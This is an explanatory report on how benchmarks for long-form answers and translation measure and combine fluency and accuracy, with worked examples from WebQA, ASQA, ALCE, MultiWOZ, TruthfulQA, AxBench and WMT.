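MAUVE compares generated texts with human texts. The two sets don't have to answer the same questions, though differences in subject can lower the score. MAUVE doesn't score individual answers, so an evaluator can't use it to find which sentences read badly.

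MAUVE is also sensitive to any difference between the collections, including length and style. If most of the human answers are single sentences and a system writes paragraphs, the two collections will tend to fall into different groups, and MAUVE will be low even if every paragraph reads well.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large such differences can be. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. Each model continued the openings of human essays, stories and news articles. The comparison included only continuations within 20% of the human continuation's length, so length could not explain the results.

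Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'. Further training had apparently given the assistants a recognisable style, which Anand and colleagues describe as polished, hedged and highly regular. They didn't test MAUVE, but it may well separate assistant text from human text too, in which case a low score would reflect the assistants' style rather than a lack of fluency.

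*MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to questions about images, uses MAUVE only as a "sanity check", as Gao and colleagues did in ALCE. The scores just have to be high enough to rule out broken text. This is a sensible use because it doesn't rely on small differences in MAUVE scores.

### Model graders told to ignore facts

A model grader can score fluency without a reference, and it can be instructed to ignore factual errors. Several papers from 2026 use rubrics (written scoring instructions) of this kind. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has one for step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) use theirs to check whether steering a model towards some style or topic damages its writing. Anand and colleagues ask a grader to compare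 two texts.

| Rubric | Scale | What the grader should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* | 1 to 5 | correctness |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 to 4 | factual content and relevance |
| Anand and colleagues | better of two texts | false or unsupported claims |
| *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* | 0 to 2 | completeness, relevance, coherence with the context, informativeness |

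Under the first three rubrics, the white-dome sentence should score as well as the correct answer. The fourth doesn't mention facts, and its grader is given only a sentence fragment, without the question or any source, so it has little to check the facts against. It could still recognise a well-known falsehood, such as a claim that Paris is in Germany.

Withholding the question and sources from a grader is probably more reliable than telling it to ignore facts, since it can't compare an answer with a document it hasn't received. Human raters in *WebGLM* (2023), a web-based question-answering system, similarly score fluency from 0 to 3 by looking at the text alone, and rate correctness and truthfulness separately.

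The rubrics also differ in what they count as fluency. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* includes readable mathematical notation. Xu and colleagues include coherence, so a well-written answer that contradicts itself could lose marks. The 0-to-2 rubric excludes coherence with the wider context and gives 0 to a repetitive sentence, which might score well on perplexity.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how sensitive graders are to rephrased instructions, includes two prompts for scoring the fluency of SummEval summaries. The short one asks for a rating of "grammar and readability". The long one defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences and lists formatting and capitalisation among the possible faults. A summary written entirely in lower case would lose marks under the long prompt, but might not under the short one. The long prompt also includes the source document,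 which makes factual errors easier to notice, though the grader doesn't need it to judge sentences.

Evaluators can test whether a grader follows its instructions by taking a set of correct answers, changing only the keyword in each (for example, "blue" to "white"), and scoring both versions. If the altered answers consistently get lower fluency scores, the grader is marking down factual errors. The same test works for BARTScore and perplexity.

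### Small differences between current systems

Even an accurate fluency score does little to distinguish systems that all write well. If a grader gives nearly every answer the top mark, the few differences in scores may come from the grader's inconsistency. This is a particular risk with a three-point scale, on which a good sentence and an excellent one both get the top mark of 2.

Metrics are generally less reliable when the systems being compared are close in quality. When Yuan and colleagues looked only at the best systems in machine translation tests, the metrics agreed less with human judgements. BARTScore's agreement fell more gradually than that of most other metrics.

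In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human choices between two long answers to the same question. They used a sample of 5,074 to study which qualities predicted the choice. They computed nine scores for each answer, including a grammar score from a grammar checker and a fluency score from a model grader. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each score a weight.

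Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, and fluency had a moderate one. Grammar had a negative weight, meaning that better grammar went with being rejected. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the two answers may not have differed much in grammar. This fits a ceiling effect, but it isn't direct evidence about current language models, because about 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people had written most of the answers. The positive weight for fluency also shows that a broader measure can detect differences that a grammar checker misses.

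Fluency scores remain useful when a model might write badly, as in the two studies of steering. Pushing a model too hard towards a topic can make its sentences repetitive or incomprehensible. Small models, partly trained models and models writing in poorly supported languages may have similar problems. These problems are much less likely in a benchmark that compares finished commercial chatbots in English.

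### Fluent answers and human judgements of accuracy

An answer's wording can also affect how accurate people think it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write texts with different degrees of assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive texts.

The experiment shows that people don't fully separate what a text claims from how it is written, even when their task is to look for mistakes. It doesn't show that better grammar hides errors, because assertiveness isn't the same as fluency. For example, "It may be blue" reads as smoothly as "It is blue".

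In the sample that Jahan and colleagues analysed, factuality also had only a moderate influence on which answer people preferred, similar to that of fluency and smaller than that of coherence and completeness. Some people may have missed the errors, while others may have noticed them but cared more about a clear and complete explanation. The data can't separate these two groups, but in either case an overall preference is a poor substitute for a judgement of accuracy.

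This matters for automatic scores because researchers usually validate them against human ratings. If raters overlook errors in confident answers, a metric that overlooks the same errors will seem accurate, and a stricter one will seem wrong. Asking for separate ratings of fluency and accuracy helps but may not be enough, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were already marking specific kinds of error and still overlooked some in confident answers. Raters are more likely to catch mistakes in confident answers if they have the correct answer or time to look it up.

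## Rules for combining fluency and accuracy

Suppose an evaluator scores two systems for fluency and accuracy. System A scores 0.95 for fluency and 0.50 for accuracy, so it writes almost perfectly but gets half its answers wrong. System B scores 0.60 for fluency and 0.75 for accuracy, so its writing is clumsier but its answers are right more often. Which system ranks first on a leaderboard depends on how the evaluator combines the two scores.

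In the table, *f* is fluency and *a* is accuracy.

| Rule | Formula | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (*f* + *a*) ÷ 2 | 0.725 | 0.675 | A |
| Product | *f* × *a* | 0.475 | 0.450 | A |
| Geometric mean | √(*f* × *a*) | 0.689 | 0.671 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 2*fa* ÷ (*f* + *a*) | 0.655 | 0.667 | B |
| Fluency threshold of 0.5, then accuracy | *a* if *f* ≥ 0.5, otherwise fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
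| Separate reporting | *f* and *a* side by side | 0.95 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.75 | none |

### How the rules trade fluency against accuracy

A weighted sum is *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *f*, where *w* is the weight on accuracy. It compares absolute differences. A leads by 0.35 on fluency and B leads by 0.25 on accuracy, so A wins if the weights are equal, and B wins once accuracy has more than about 58% of the weight. A sum also lets a high score on one measure make up for a zero on the other. If the white-dome sentence got full marks for fluency and none for accuracy, it would score 0.5 with equal weights.

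The product rule ranks systems by the ratios between their scores. A's fluency is 1.58 times B's, and B's accuracy is 1.5 times A's, so A ranks slightly higher. A zero on either score makes the product zero, as with the white-dome sentence in WebQA. Products also look low, since two scores of 0.7 give only 0.49. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, which brings the result back to 0.7. The square root doesn't change the order, so both rules rank systems the same way if the evaluator applies them to the systems' average scores.

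The harmonic mean, as in F1, stays close to the lower of the two scores. A's lower score is 0.50 and B's is 0.60, so B wins. This rule rewards balance rather than accuracy. If A's scores were swapped, giving it a fluency of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.95, its harmonic mean would still be 0.655 and it would still lose to B, despite being more accurate.

With a threshold, the evaluator sets a minimum fluency and ranks the systems that reach it by accuracy alone. If the minimum is 0.5, a fluency of 0.51 counts as much as 0.99, while 0.49 disqualifies a system. The result can depend heavily on the cut-off. For example, a cut-off of 0.65 disqualifies system B, so system A wins.

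When fluency and accuracy are reported separately, one system beats another only if it scores at least as well on both and better on at least one. Neither A nor B meets this condition, so readers have to decide which score matters more.

The rules also respond differently to a change of scale, which matters because fluency scores have no natural scale. Suppose the evaluator switches to a stricter fluency program that halves every score, so that A gets 0.475 and B gets 0.30. The equally weighted sum now ranks B higher (0.525 against 0.488), and the harmonic mean now ranks A higher (0.487 against 0.429). Both rankings are reversed, although neither system has changed. Both systems fail the threshold of 0.5. The product and the geometric mean still rank A higher, because halving every fluency score halves every product.

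### Multiplying before or after averaging

An evaluator who multiplies fluency by accuracy can either average each score over the whole test and then multiply the averages, or multiply the two scores for each answer and then average the products. Chang and colleagues chose the second method for WebQA.

These can give very different results. Suppose two systems answer two questions each:

| | First answer | Second answer | Average *f* | Average *a* | Average of *f* × *a* |
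|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | *f* = 0.9, *a* = 1 | *f* = 0.3, *a* = 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| System D | *f* = 0.3, *a* = 1 | *f* = 0.9, *a* = 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Systems C and D have the same average fluency and accuracy, so multiplying the averages gives 0.30 for both. Only the per-answer product shows that C wrote one answer that was both correct and well written, while D wrote its correct answer clumsily and got the well-written one wrong.

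The difference between the two methods is the covariance, which measures whether fluency and accuracy tend to be high in the same answers:

- Average of (*f* × *a*) = average *f* × average *a* + cov(*f*, *a*)
- cov(*f*, *a*) = average of (*f* − average *f*) × (*a* − average *a*)

This follows from writing each score as its average plus a deviation and multiplying the two scores. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the terms with a single deviation cancel over the whole test. The remaining terms are the product of the averages and the average product of the deviations, which is the covariance. The covariance is +0.15 for C and −0.15 for D.

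PICa, the GPT-3 system that Chang and colleagues tested, averaged 0.571 for fluency and 0.616 for accuracy when given the correct sources. The product of these averages is 0.352, but PICa's combined score was 0.401, so the covariance between fluency and accuracy was 0.049.

If accuracy is all-or-nothing, dividing the combined score by average accuracy gives the average fluency of the right answers, because wrong answers add nothing to the combined score. WebQA gives partial credit on some questions, so the last two columns below are approximate. All figures are multiplied by 100.

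| Who or what answered | Product of averages | Combined score | Covariance | Fluency of right answers | Fluency of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP, question only | 7.7 | 13.4 | 5.7 | 60 | 28 |
| VLP, correct sources | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.5 | 61 | 34 |
| PICa, question only | 20.7 | 28.8 | 8.1 | 66 | 33 |
| PICa, correct sources | 35.2 | 40.1 | 4.9 | 65 | 44 |
| People | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.4 | 56 | 47 |

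The covariance is positive in every row, so right answers got higher fluency scores than wrong ones. One would expect this if the fluency score measures similarity to the reference, since an answer with the right fact is closer to it. Easy questions may also have more predictable wording. The covariance for people is almost zero because nearly all their answers were right, which leaves little variation in accuracy.

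WebQA's combined score is roughly accuracy multiplied by the fluency of the right answers. The fluency of wrong answers doesn't count, which seems sensible. But under this rule VLP, answering without any sources, got more credit for each right answer than people did.

Covariance affects the leaderboard scores of two later WebQA systems. VLMT has a fluency of 64.0 and an accuracy of 66.7, and *RAMQA* reports 64.1 and 66.6 for its own system. The product of these averages is 42.7 for both systems, but the combined score is 47.6 for VLMT and 48.1 for RAMQA, because RAMQA's higher fluency scores coincided slightly more often with its right answers.

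### A system that exploits averages

Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style, such as formal English, without changing its meaning. Researchers usually score the output for style, meaning and fluency. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a deliberately useless system to test what happens when researchers average each score across all outputs before combining the three.

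The useless system copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random human-written sentence in the target style. Both kinds of output are fluent, but the copies have the wrong style and the random sentences have the wrong meaning. The table compares this system with two published ones on a test of converting sentences between informal and formal style, in both directions.

| System | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | Average of per-sentence products |
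|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT (2019) | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM (2020) | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |

The useless system, which never rewrites anything, ranks first on the geometric mean of the averages but far behind when the scores are multiplied for each sentence. On a second test, about imitating Shakespeare, its geometric mean was 51.6, between the two published systems' 50.8 and 53.5, and it again came last on the per-sentence product.

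Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 earlier papers on style transfer. Only five combined their scores, and only three of those did so sentence by sentence.

WebQA's per-answer product closes this loophole. A system can't collect fluency from one set of answers and accuracy from another.

### Why a less accurate system outscores people on WebQA

*RAMQA* calls the combined score the key metric for WebQA, and Zhao and colleagues say it matters most. The table lists four systems from their leaderboard and the human result from Chang and colleagues.

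| Who or what answered | Fluency | Accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERQA (2023) | 61.7 | 63.9 | 44.4 |
| RAMQA (2025) | 64.1 | 66.6 | 48.1 |
| People | 55.1 | 94.3 | 52.4 |
| AETGA (2024) | 68.3 | 72.8 | 54.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues (December 2025) | 70.8 | 76.3 | 58.3 |

Two systems have a higher combined score than people, although both lost at least a fifth of the accuracy marks and people lost only about one in 17. Zhao and colleagues' system is 81% as accurate as people, but its correct answers have an average fluency of about 76.4, which is 1.37 times the average of 55.6 for people's correct answers. Its combined score is therefore 11% higher (0.81 × 1.37 = 1.11).

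Even if people had answered every question correctly, their combined score would have been 55.1, still below 58.3. Each product would have equalled the answer's fluency, so the combined score would have been their average fluency.

People don't lose under every rule:

| Rule | People | Zhao and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| WebQA's per-answer product | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| Geometric mean of averages | 72.1 | 73.5 |
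| Harmonic mean of averages | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| Equally weighted sum | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Fluency threshold of 50, then accuracy | 94.3 | 76.3 |

The harmonic mean ranked the more accurate system higher in the example with A and B, but here it ranks the less accurate one higher, because people score lower on fluency than on accuracy. The threshold rule favours people only if the fluency cut-off is low enough. A cut-off of 60 would disqualify them, even though they wrote the sentences that define good writing on this benchmark.

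People would probably score higher than the system if an evaluator took the geometric mean of each answer's fluency and accuracy, then averaged the results. For a right answer with an accuracy of 1, the geometric mean is the square root of its fluency, so differences in fluency count for less. If every right answer had the average fluency, people would score about 70 and the system about 67. The product and the geometric mean therefore give the same ranking when an evaluator applies them to averages, but can give different rankings when the evaluator applies them to single answers.

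The two results also come from different conditions. The human figures are listed with the results for correct sources, while Zhao and colleagues' system had to find its own sources, which is harder. But each human answer was compared with one fewer reference. At an accuracy of 94.3, people's correct answers would have needed an average fluency of about 62, instead of 56, to equal the system's score. An extra reference would have raised their fluency, but probably by less than that.

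The reversal is therefore a real result of WebQA's scoring rule, but it isn't evidence that the system answers questions better than people do.

Smaller differences in fluency matter too. *RAMQA* reports that its system's combined score is 8.3% higher than PERQA's, but this reflects a 4.2% gain in accuracy and a 3.9% gain in fluency (1.042 × 1.039 ≈ 1.083). A reader who sees only the combined score could easily overestimate how much more often the newer system is right.

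*MMAPG* (2025), which describes a system that needs no training on WebQA, reports fluency and accuracy separately. Its system is ahead of PERQA on accuracy (65.9 against 63.9) and behind on fluency (56.4 against 61.7). Multiplying the averages gives 37.2 for MMAPG and 39.4 for PERQA, so a combined score would probably have hidden the gain in accuracy. PERQA had trained on WebQA and so had the chance to learn how its answers are phrased. (The comparison needs some caution, because the same table gives the older system SKURG an accuracy of 63.4, while Zhao and colleagues list it at 57.1.)

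### What training did to the two scores

Zhao and colleagues trained their system in two stages. In the first, the model learned to judge whether a source is relevant to a question by replying "Yes" or "No". In the second, it learned to choose the best sources and write the answer. It earned rewards for using the required format, choosing the right sources, and writing an answer close to the reference, as measured by BARTScore.

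To measure the effect of each stage, they trained several versions of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model on 5,000 selected questions and tested them on WebQA's official test set. One version skipped the second stage, and another replaced its rewards with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

| Second stage | Fluency | Accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
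| None | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.4 |
| Supervised training | 49.7 | 53.0 | 34.9 |
| Rewards, including BARTScore | 67.3 | 66.5 | 50.9 |

Supervised training in the second stage raised accuracy by only 0.6 points compared with no second stage, but the combined score rose by 10.5 points, or 43%, almost entirely because fluency improved. The model had probably learned the sentence patterns of WebQA's answers, which the first stage had not trained it to produce.

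Training with rewards then added another 17.6 points of fluency and 13.5 points of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this training is critical for both. They suggest that supervised training makes a model fit the patterns of one task too closely, while training with rewards improves the model without damaging what it already knows.

This comparison doesn't establish how much the BARTScore reward contributed, because the supervised version lost all three rewards at once. It was also worse at finding sources (retrieval F1 of 63.4 against 76.9), which would lower its accuracy. Removing only the BARTScore reward would have isolated its effect. Still, a high fluency score is weak evidence that a system's sentences read well if the system was trained on the same metric.

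AETGA had already passed the human score in 2024, so the reversal can happen without Zhao and colleagues' reward. Any training that brings a system's phrasing closer to the references can have a similar effect.

### ASQA's geometric mean

For ASQA's ambiguous questions, Stelmakh and colleagues combine Disambig-F1, the score from the reading model, with ROUGE-L, which they use for the quality of the text:

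- DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

DR stands for disambiguation and ROUGE. Stelmakh and colleagues chose the geometric mean to penalise a system that raises one score but greatly lowers the other. They also scored the fake system that repeats the question eight times, as a lower bound on the task. The table also shows what an ordinary average would give.

| Source of the answers | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | Ordinary average | DR |
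|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, eight times over | 15.3 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| T5 from memory | 33.5 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 15.7 |
| The top retrieved passage, unedited | 30.5 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| T5 with one retrieved passage | 40.3 | 21.2 | 30.8 | 29.2 |
| T5 with five retrieved passages | 43.0 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| People who searched for themselves | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.4 | 42.3 |

Repeating the question gets half the ROUGE-L score of the unedited passage, but a DR of only 1.5. The rounded scores in the table would give 1.7, but the published figure is consistent with a Disambig-F1 of 0.15 before rounding. When the two scores are close together, as they are for the unedited passage, the geometric mean is almost the same as the ordinary average, so the choice between them matters mainly for systems that score much higher on one measure than on the other.

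DR also reverses the Disambig-F1 ranking of two serious systems. The unedited passage has a higher Disambig-F1 than T5 with one passage, but it is about three times as long, which lowers its ROUGE-L, so T5 scores slightly higher on DR. Here ROUGE-L penalizes padding more than it measures fluency.

The published DR scores match the result of combining each system's averages, so ASQA averages before combining. In principle, this allows the trick that Krishna and colleagues used. A system could give well-written but uninformative paragraphs for some questions and bare lists of facts for others, so that each half offset the other's weakness. None of the systems that Stelmakh and colleagues tested appears to do this.

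### ALCE's separate scores

In ALCE, Gao and colleagues report fluency (as MAUVE), correctness, citation recall and citation precision without combining them, and argue that the scores together are hard to cheat. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant.

ALCE tested two shortcuts on ASQA questions. One copies the top retrieved passage and cites it as the source, and the other copies only the first two sentences of that passage. The last two columns, which are not from ALCE, combine fluency, correctness and citation recall to show the results two possible rules would have given.

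| Output | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Average of three | Product of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Top passage, copied | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 51.8 | 7.3 |
| First two sentences, copied | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 61.6 | 12.5 |

Both shortcuts get nearly perfect citation scores, since a passage supports its own sentences. (The main results in Gao and colleagues' paper give ChatGPT a citation precision of 72.5 rather than 63.0, but both figures are far below the shortcuts' scores.) The first shortcut can be detected by its low fluency and the second by its low correctness.

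An ordinary average of fluency and accuracy ranks the two copied sentences above ChatGPT, although they contain less than half as many of the required facts. Multiplying the two scores ranks ChatGPT first.

Gao and colleagues attribute the full passage's low MAUVE score to its unusual length compared with human answers, not to bad writing, so the score is a questionable measure of the passage's fluency. In Stelmakh and colleagues' human comparisons on 45 ASQA questions, a copied passage earned 42.2% of the available points for fluency, slightly more than the 38.9% for T5's rewritten answer. Those passages came from a different search system, but the result suggests that copied text can read well enough.

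ALCE could not have multiplied fluency and accuracy scores for each answer, as WebQA does, because its fluency metric, MAUVE, does not score single answers. ALCE uses MAUVE as a sanity check, which is close to a fluency threshold, though the paper sets no cut-off.

### MultiWOZ: adding BLEU to task success

MultiWOZ is a dataset of about 10,000 conversations in which a user asks an assistant about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar subjects. As *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) explains, researchers often report a weighted sum for it:

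- Combined score = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

The combined score uses BLEU as a proxy for fluency. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) defines the other two parts, Inform and Success. Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the system's last offer on each subject meets the user's requirements, such as a cheap restaurant in the centre. Success is the percentage in which the system also gives every detail the user wants, such as a phone number.

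Each part can reach 100, so the maximum is 200. One point of BLEU is worth two points of Success. Because the two parts are added, a system could score 100 with a BLEU of zero if it gave all the right information in text that shared no phrasing with the references.

Another problem is that BLEU depends on how each team prepares the text. Before scoring, researchers replace names, addresses and other details with placeholders, so that a wrong restaurant name doesn't affect BLEU. Nekvinda and Dušek found five different ways of doing this among 13 systems, and only 17.5% of the test responses that contained placeholders came out the same under all five. Each team computed BLEU against its own version of the references, so the same reply could get different scores. Nekvinda and Dušek also found differences in how teams computed Inform and Success, and concluded that the published scores can't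 be compared directly.

### TruthfulQA: requiring both at once

On TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, a system can avoid every false statement by refusing to answer, which is the opposite problem to writing well but getting facts wrong. Raters following the instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) therefore judge whether an answer is truthful separately from whether it is informative. For example, "I am not sure" counts as truthful but not informative, while the reverse is true of "7 years of bad luck" as an answer to what happens if you smash a mirror.

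The true-and-informative rate is the share of answers judged both true and informative. If each judgement is 0 or 1, the rate is the average of the two judgements' product for each answer. WebQA uses the same calculation, but with fluency in place of informativeness.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) shows how many of four language models answered each question truthfully, informatively or both. Averaging over questions and models gives these approximate rates:

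| Type of answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Truthful | 33% |
| Informative | 86% |
| Truthful and informative | 19% |

Multiplying the first two rates gives 28%, which overstates the actual rate of 19% by almost half. The covariance is therefore about −0.09, whereas it was positive for every WebQA system. Many of the truthful answers were truthful because they said nothing useful. The models were old, the largest being GPT-3, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that sometimes declines to answer.

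### AxBench and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, use a harmonic mean to evaluate steering towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A model grader gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how closely it relates to the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, writes out the formula for one response, where *c*, *i* and *f* are the three scores:

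- Overall score = 3 ÷ (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

The evaluator then takes the ordinary average over all responses. If any of the three scores is zero, the evaluator sets the overall score to zero to avoid dividing by zero.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

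An ordinary average would give the last two rows the same score, even though a response with noticeable flaws may still be usable and one that isn't fluent at all probably isn't. The difference matters because stronger steering tends to bring out the concept but damage the writing. Wu and colleagues use the overall score to choose the steering strength, so a rule that scored broken text too highly could select settings that produce it. They choose the strength on one half of the instructions and report results on the other half, which prevents a lucky choice from inflating the score.

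*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this harmonic mean to choose a steering strength for some of its tests, but leaves it out of the 15 metrics it reports. It plots how well each method brings out the concept against the damage the method does elsewhere, at different strengths. On one model, the A-PSR method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised measures of side effects. Across both models tested, no method that alters a model's internal activations beat a well-written prompt on the concept score without causing more side effects. A single overall score could have ranked a method with more side effects first without showing them.

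## How much weight fluency and accuracy should get

Any rule that combines fluency and accuracy into one score determines how much each counts, and the rules in the previous section differ greatly in this. Machine translation researchers have argued for decades about how to balance the two. A translation has to keep the meaning of the source text, which they call adequacy or accuracy, and read well in the new language.

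### From two scores to one and back

Much of this argument has taken place at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams enter their systems in a contest. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) trace how the raters' task changed until it used the error types in the table's sixth row.

| Date | Evaluation | What raters gave |
|---|---|---|
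| 1966 | ALPAC, a US review of machine translation | intelligibility and fidelity |
| 1993 | DARPA, the US defence research agency | adequacy and fluency |
| 2006 | WMT | adequacy and fluency |
| 2008 | WMT | a ranking of the translations |
| from about 2016 | WMT | one score per sentence |
| from about 2021 | WMT, for some languages | errors, each with a type and a severity |
| 2024 | WMT | errors without types, and one score from 0 to 100 |

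Flamich and colleagues give two reasons for the move to a single score. There were no agreed definitions of fluency and accuracy, which made rating guidelines hard to write, and systems tuned only to match a reference had become fluent anyway. Raters' scores for the two also tended to rise and fall together, so many researchers concluded that people couldn't tell them apart.

MQM restored the distinction between accuracy and fluency by giving each error a type. A major error usually carries a penalty of five points and a minor error a penalty of one. An evaluator can add up all the penalties, or add up those for accuracy and fluency separately. The 2024 method, ESA, is quicker but doesn't record error types. Its 0-to-100 scale leans towards accuracy, because most of its labelled points describe how much of the meaning is preserved.

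In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) return to scoring accuracy and fluency separately, each out of 100. Thirteen professional translators scored English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest and marked the errors. They took a median of 6.3 minutes per passage, compared with 34 seconds in the contest's original evaluation, and found about seven times as many errors.

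When Popov and colleagues averaged the fluency and accuracy scores, a human translation and the best system, Dubformer, were almost level (83.94 and 83.87). When they added up error penalties instead, Dubformer did better, with 8.21 penalty points per passage against 9.38 for the human translation. They conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. An equally weighted average hides this difference. The study covers only one pair of languages.

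### Why the two scores can rise together and still conflict

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, explain how the two scores can be correlated and still trade off. They give three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", with scores out of 25 based on MQM errors:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
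| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The first translation uses "gave" instead of "issued", which is natural but less exact. The third has the right verb, but in a tense that Germans normally keep for formal writing. None of the three is both the most accurate and the most fluent.

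Across a large set of WMT translations, accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39. But when Lim and colleagues compared different translations of the same sentence, the correlation was negative for most sentences. This kind of reversal between pooled and grouped data is called Simpson's paradox. One likely cause is that sentences vary in difficulty. Most systems translate easy sentences well in both respects and hard ones badly in both, which produces a positive correlation overall even if the more accurate translations of a given sentence tend to be less fluent.

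They also argue from probability. For a source text *x* and a translation *y*:

- p(*y* | *x*) ∝ p(*x* | *y*) × p(*y*)

Here p(*x* | *y*) stands for accuracy, since it is high if a reader could recover the source from the translation, and p(*y*) stands for fluency. Good translations of the same text all have a similarly high p(*y* | *x*), so the product on the right is roughly constant among them, and a translation with a larger value for one factor must have a smaller value for the other.

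The model's probabilities showed the expected trade-off between fluency and accuracy in most sentences. However, the trade-off was strongest in different sentences in the human ratings. The ratings may also exaggerate the trade-off, because each error usually counts against only one quality. If two translations have the same number of errors and the rater assigns them to different types, the fluency and accuracy scores will automatically be negatively correlated.

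*Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026), a small study, shows how easily an evaluator could miss the conflict between fluency and accuracy. Eleven native speakers rated 20 translated sentences, and the fluency and accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.865. The study tested one system with one translation per sentence, so it could only compare easy sentences with hard ones. The system was also fairly weak, averaging about 3.4 out of 5 on both scales, so it had plenty of room to improve on both.

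### The limit on being accurate and natural

Flamich and colleagues put the conflict into a theorem about whole systems:

- Accuracy = −(average distance between the system's translations and the references)
- Naturalness = −(distance between the system's output as a whole and ordinary text in the target language)

The distance for accuracy can come from any metric that compares a translation with a reference or with the source. Measuring naturalness means comparing two probability distributions, as MAUVE does, without using the source. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could distinguish a collection of its translations from text that people wrote in that language. A system that ignored its input and returned random sentences from German newspapers would be perfectly natural but useless for translation.

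They then define A(*N*) as the best accuracy any system can reach with a naturalness of at least *N*, and prove two things about it.

1. A(*N*) never rises as *N* rises. A stricter naturalness requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from, so the best remaining one can't be more accurate than before.
2. For common distance measures, the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. Suppose you send half your texts, at random, to one system and half to another. The mixture has the average of their accuracies and at least the average of their naturalness, so the curve can't sag below a straight line between the two.

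If we start from the most accurate system, the first gains in naturalness therefore reduce accuracy only a little, and later gains reduce it more and more.

The theorem alone doesn't rule out a flat curve, on which one system is best at both. To rule that out, Flamich and colleagues also assume that what counts as natural English shouldn't depend on the source language. The most accurate system's output does depend on the source language, so it would match ordinary English only by coincidence. This is plausible for translation. For example, "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" specifies a female teacher, but "My teacher is nice" omits this detail and "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd. Many sentences don't have this problem, which is consistent with the theory because it concerns a system's whole output.

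To estimate the curve, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each sentence in a WMT test set. A program scored each translation for accuracy and for how predictable it was to another language model, then picked the best one under many weightings of the two scores. The resulting curve was falling and concave, as predicted, but picking by a weighted sum always gives this shape unless the same translation wins under every weighting. The experiment does show that the most accurate translation often wasn't the most natural.

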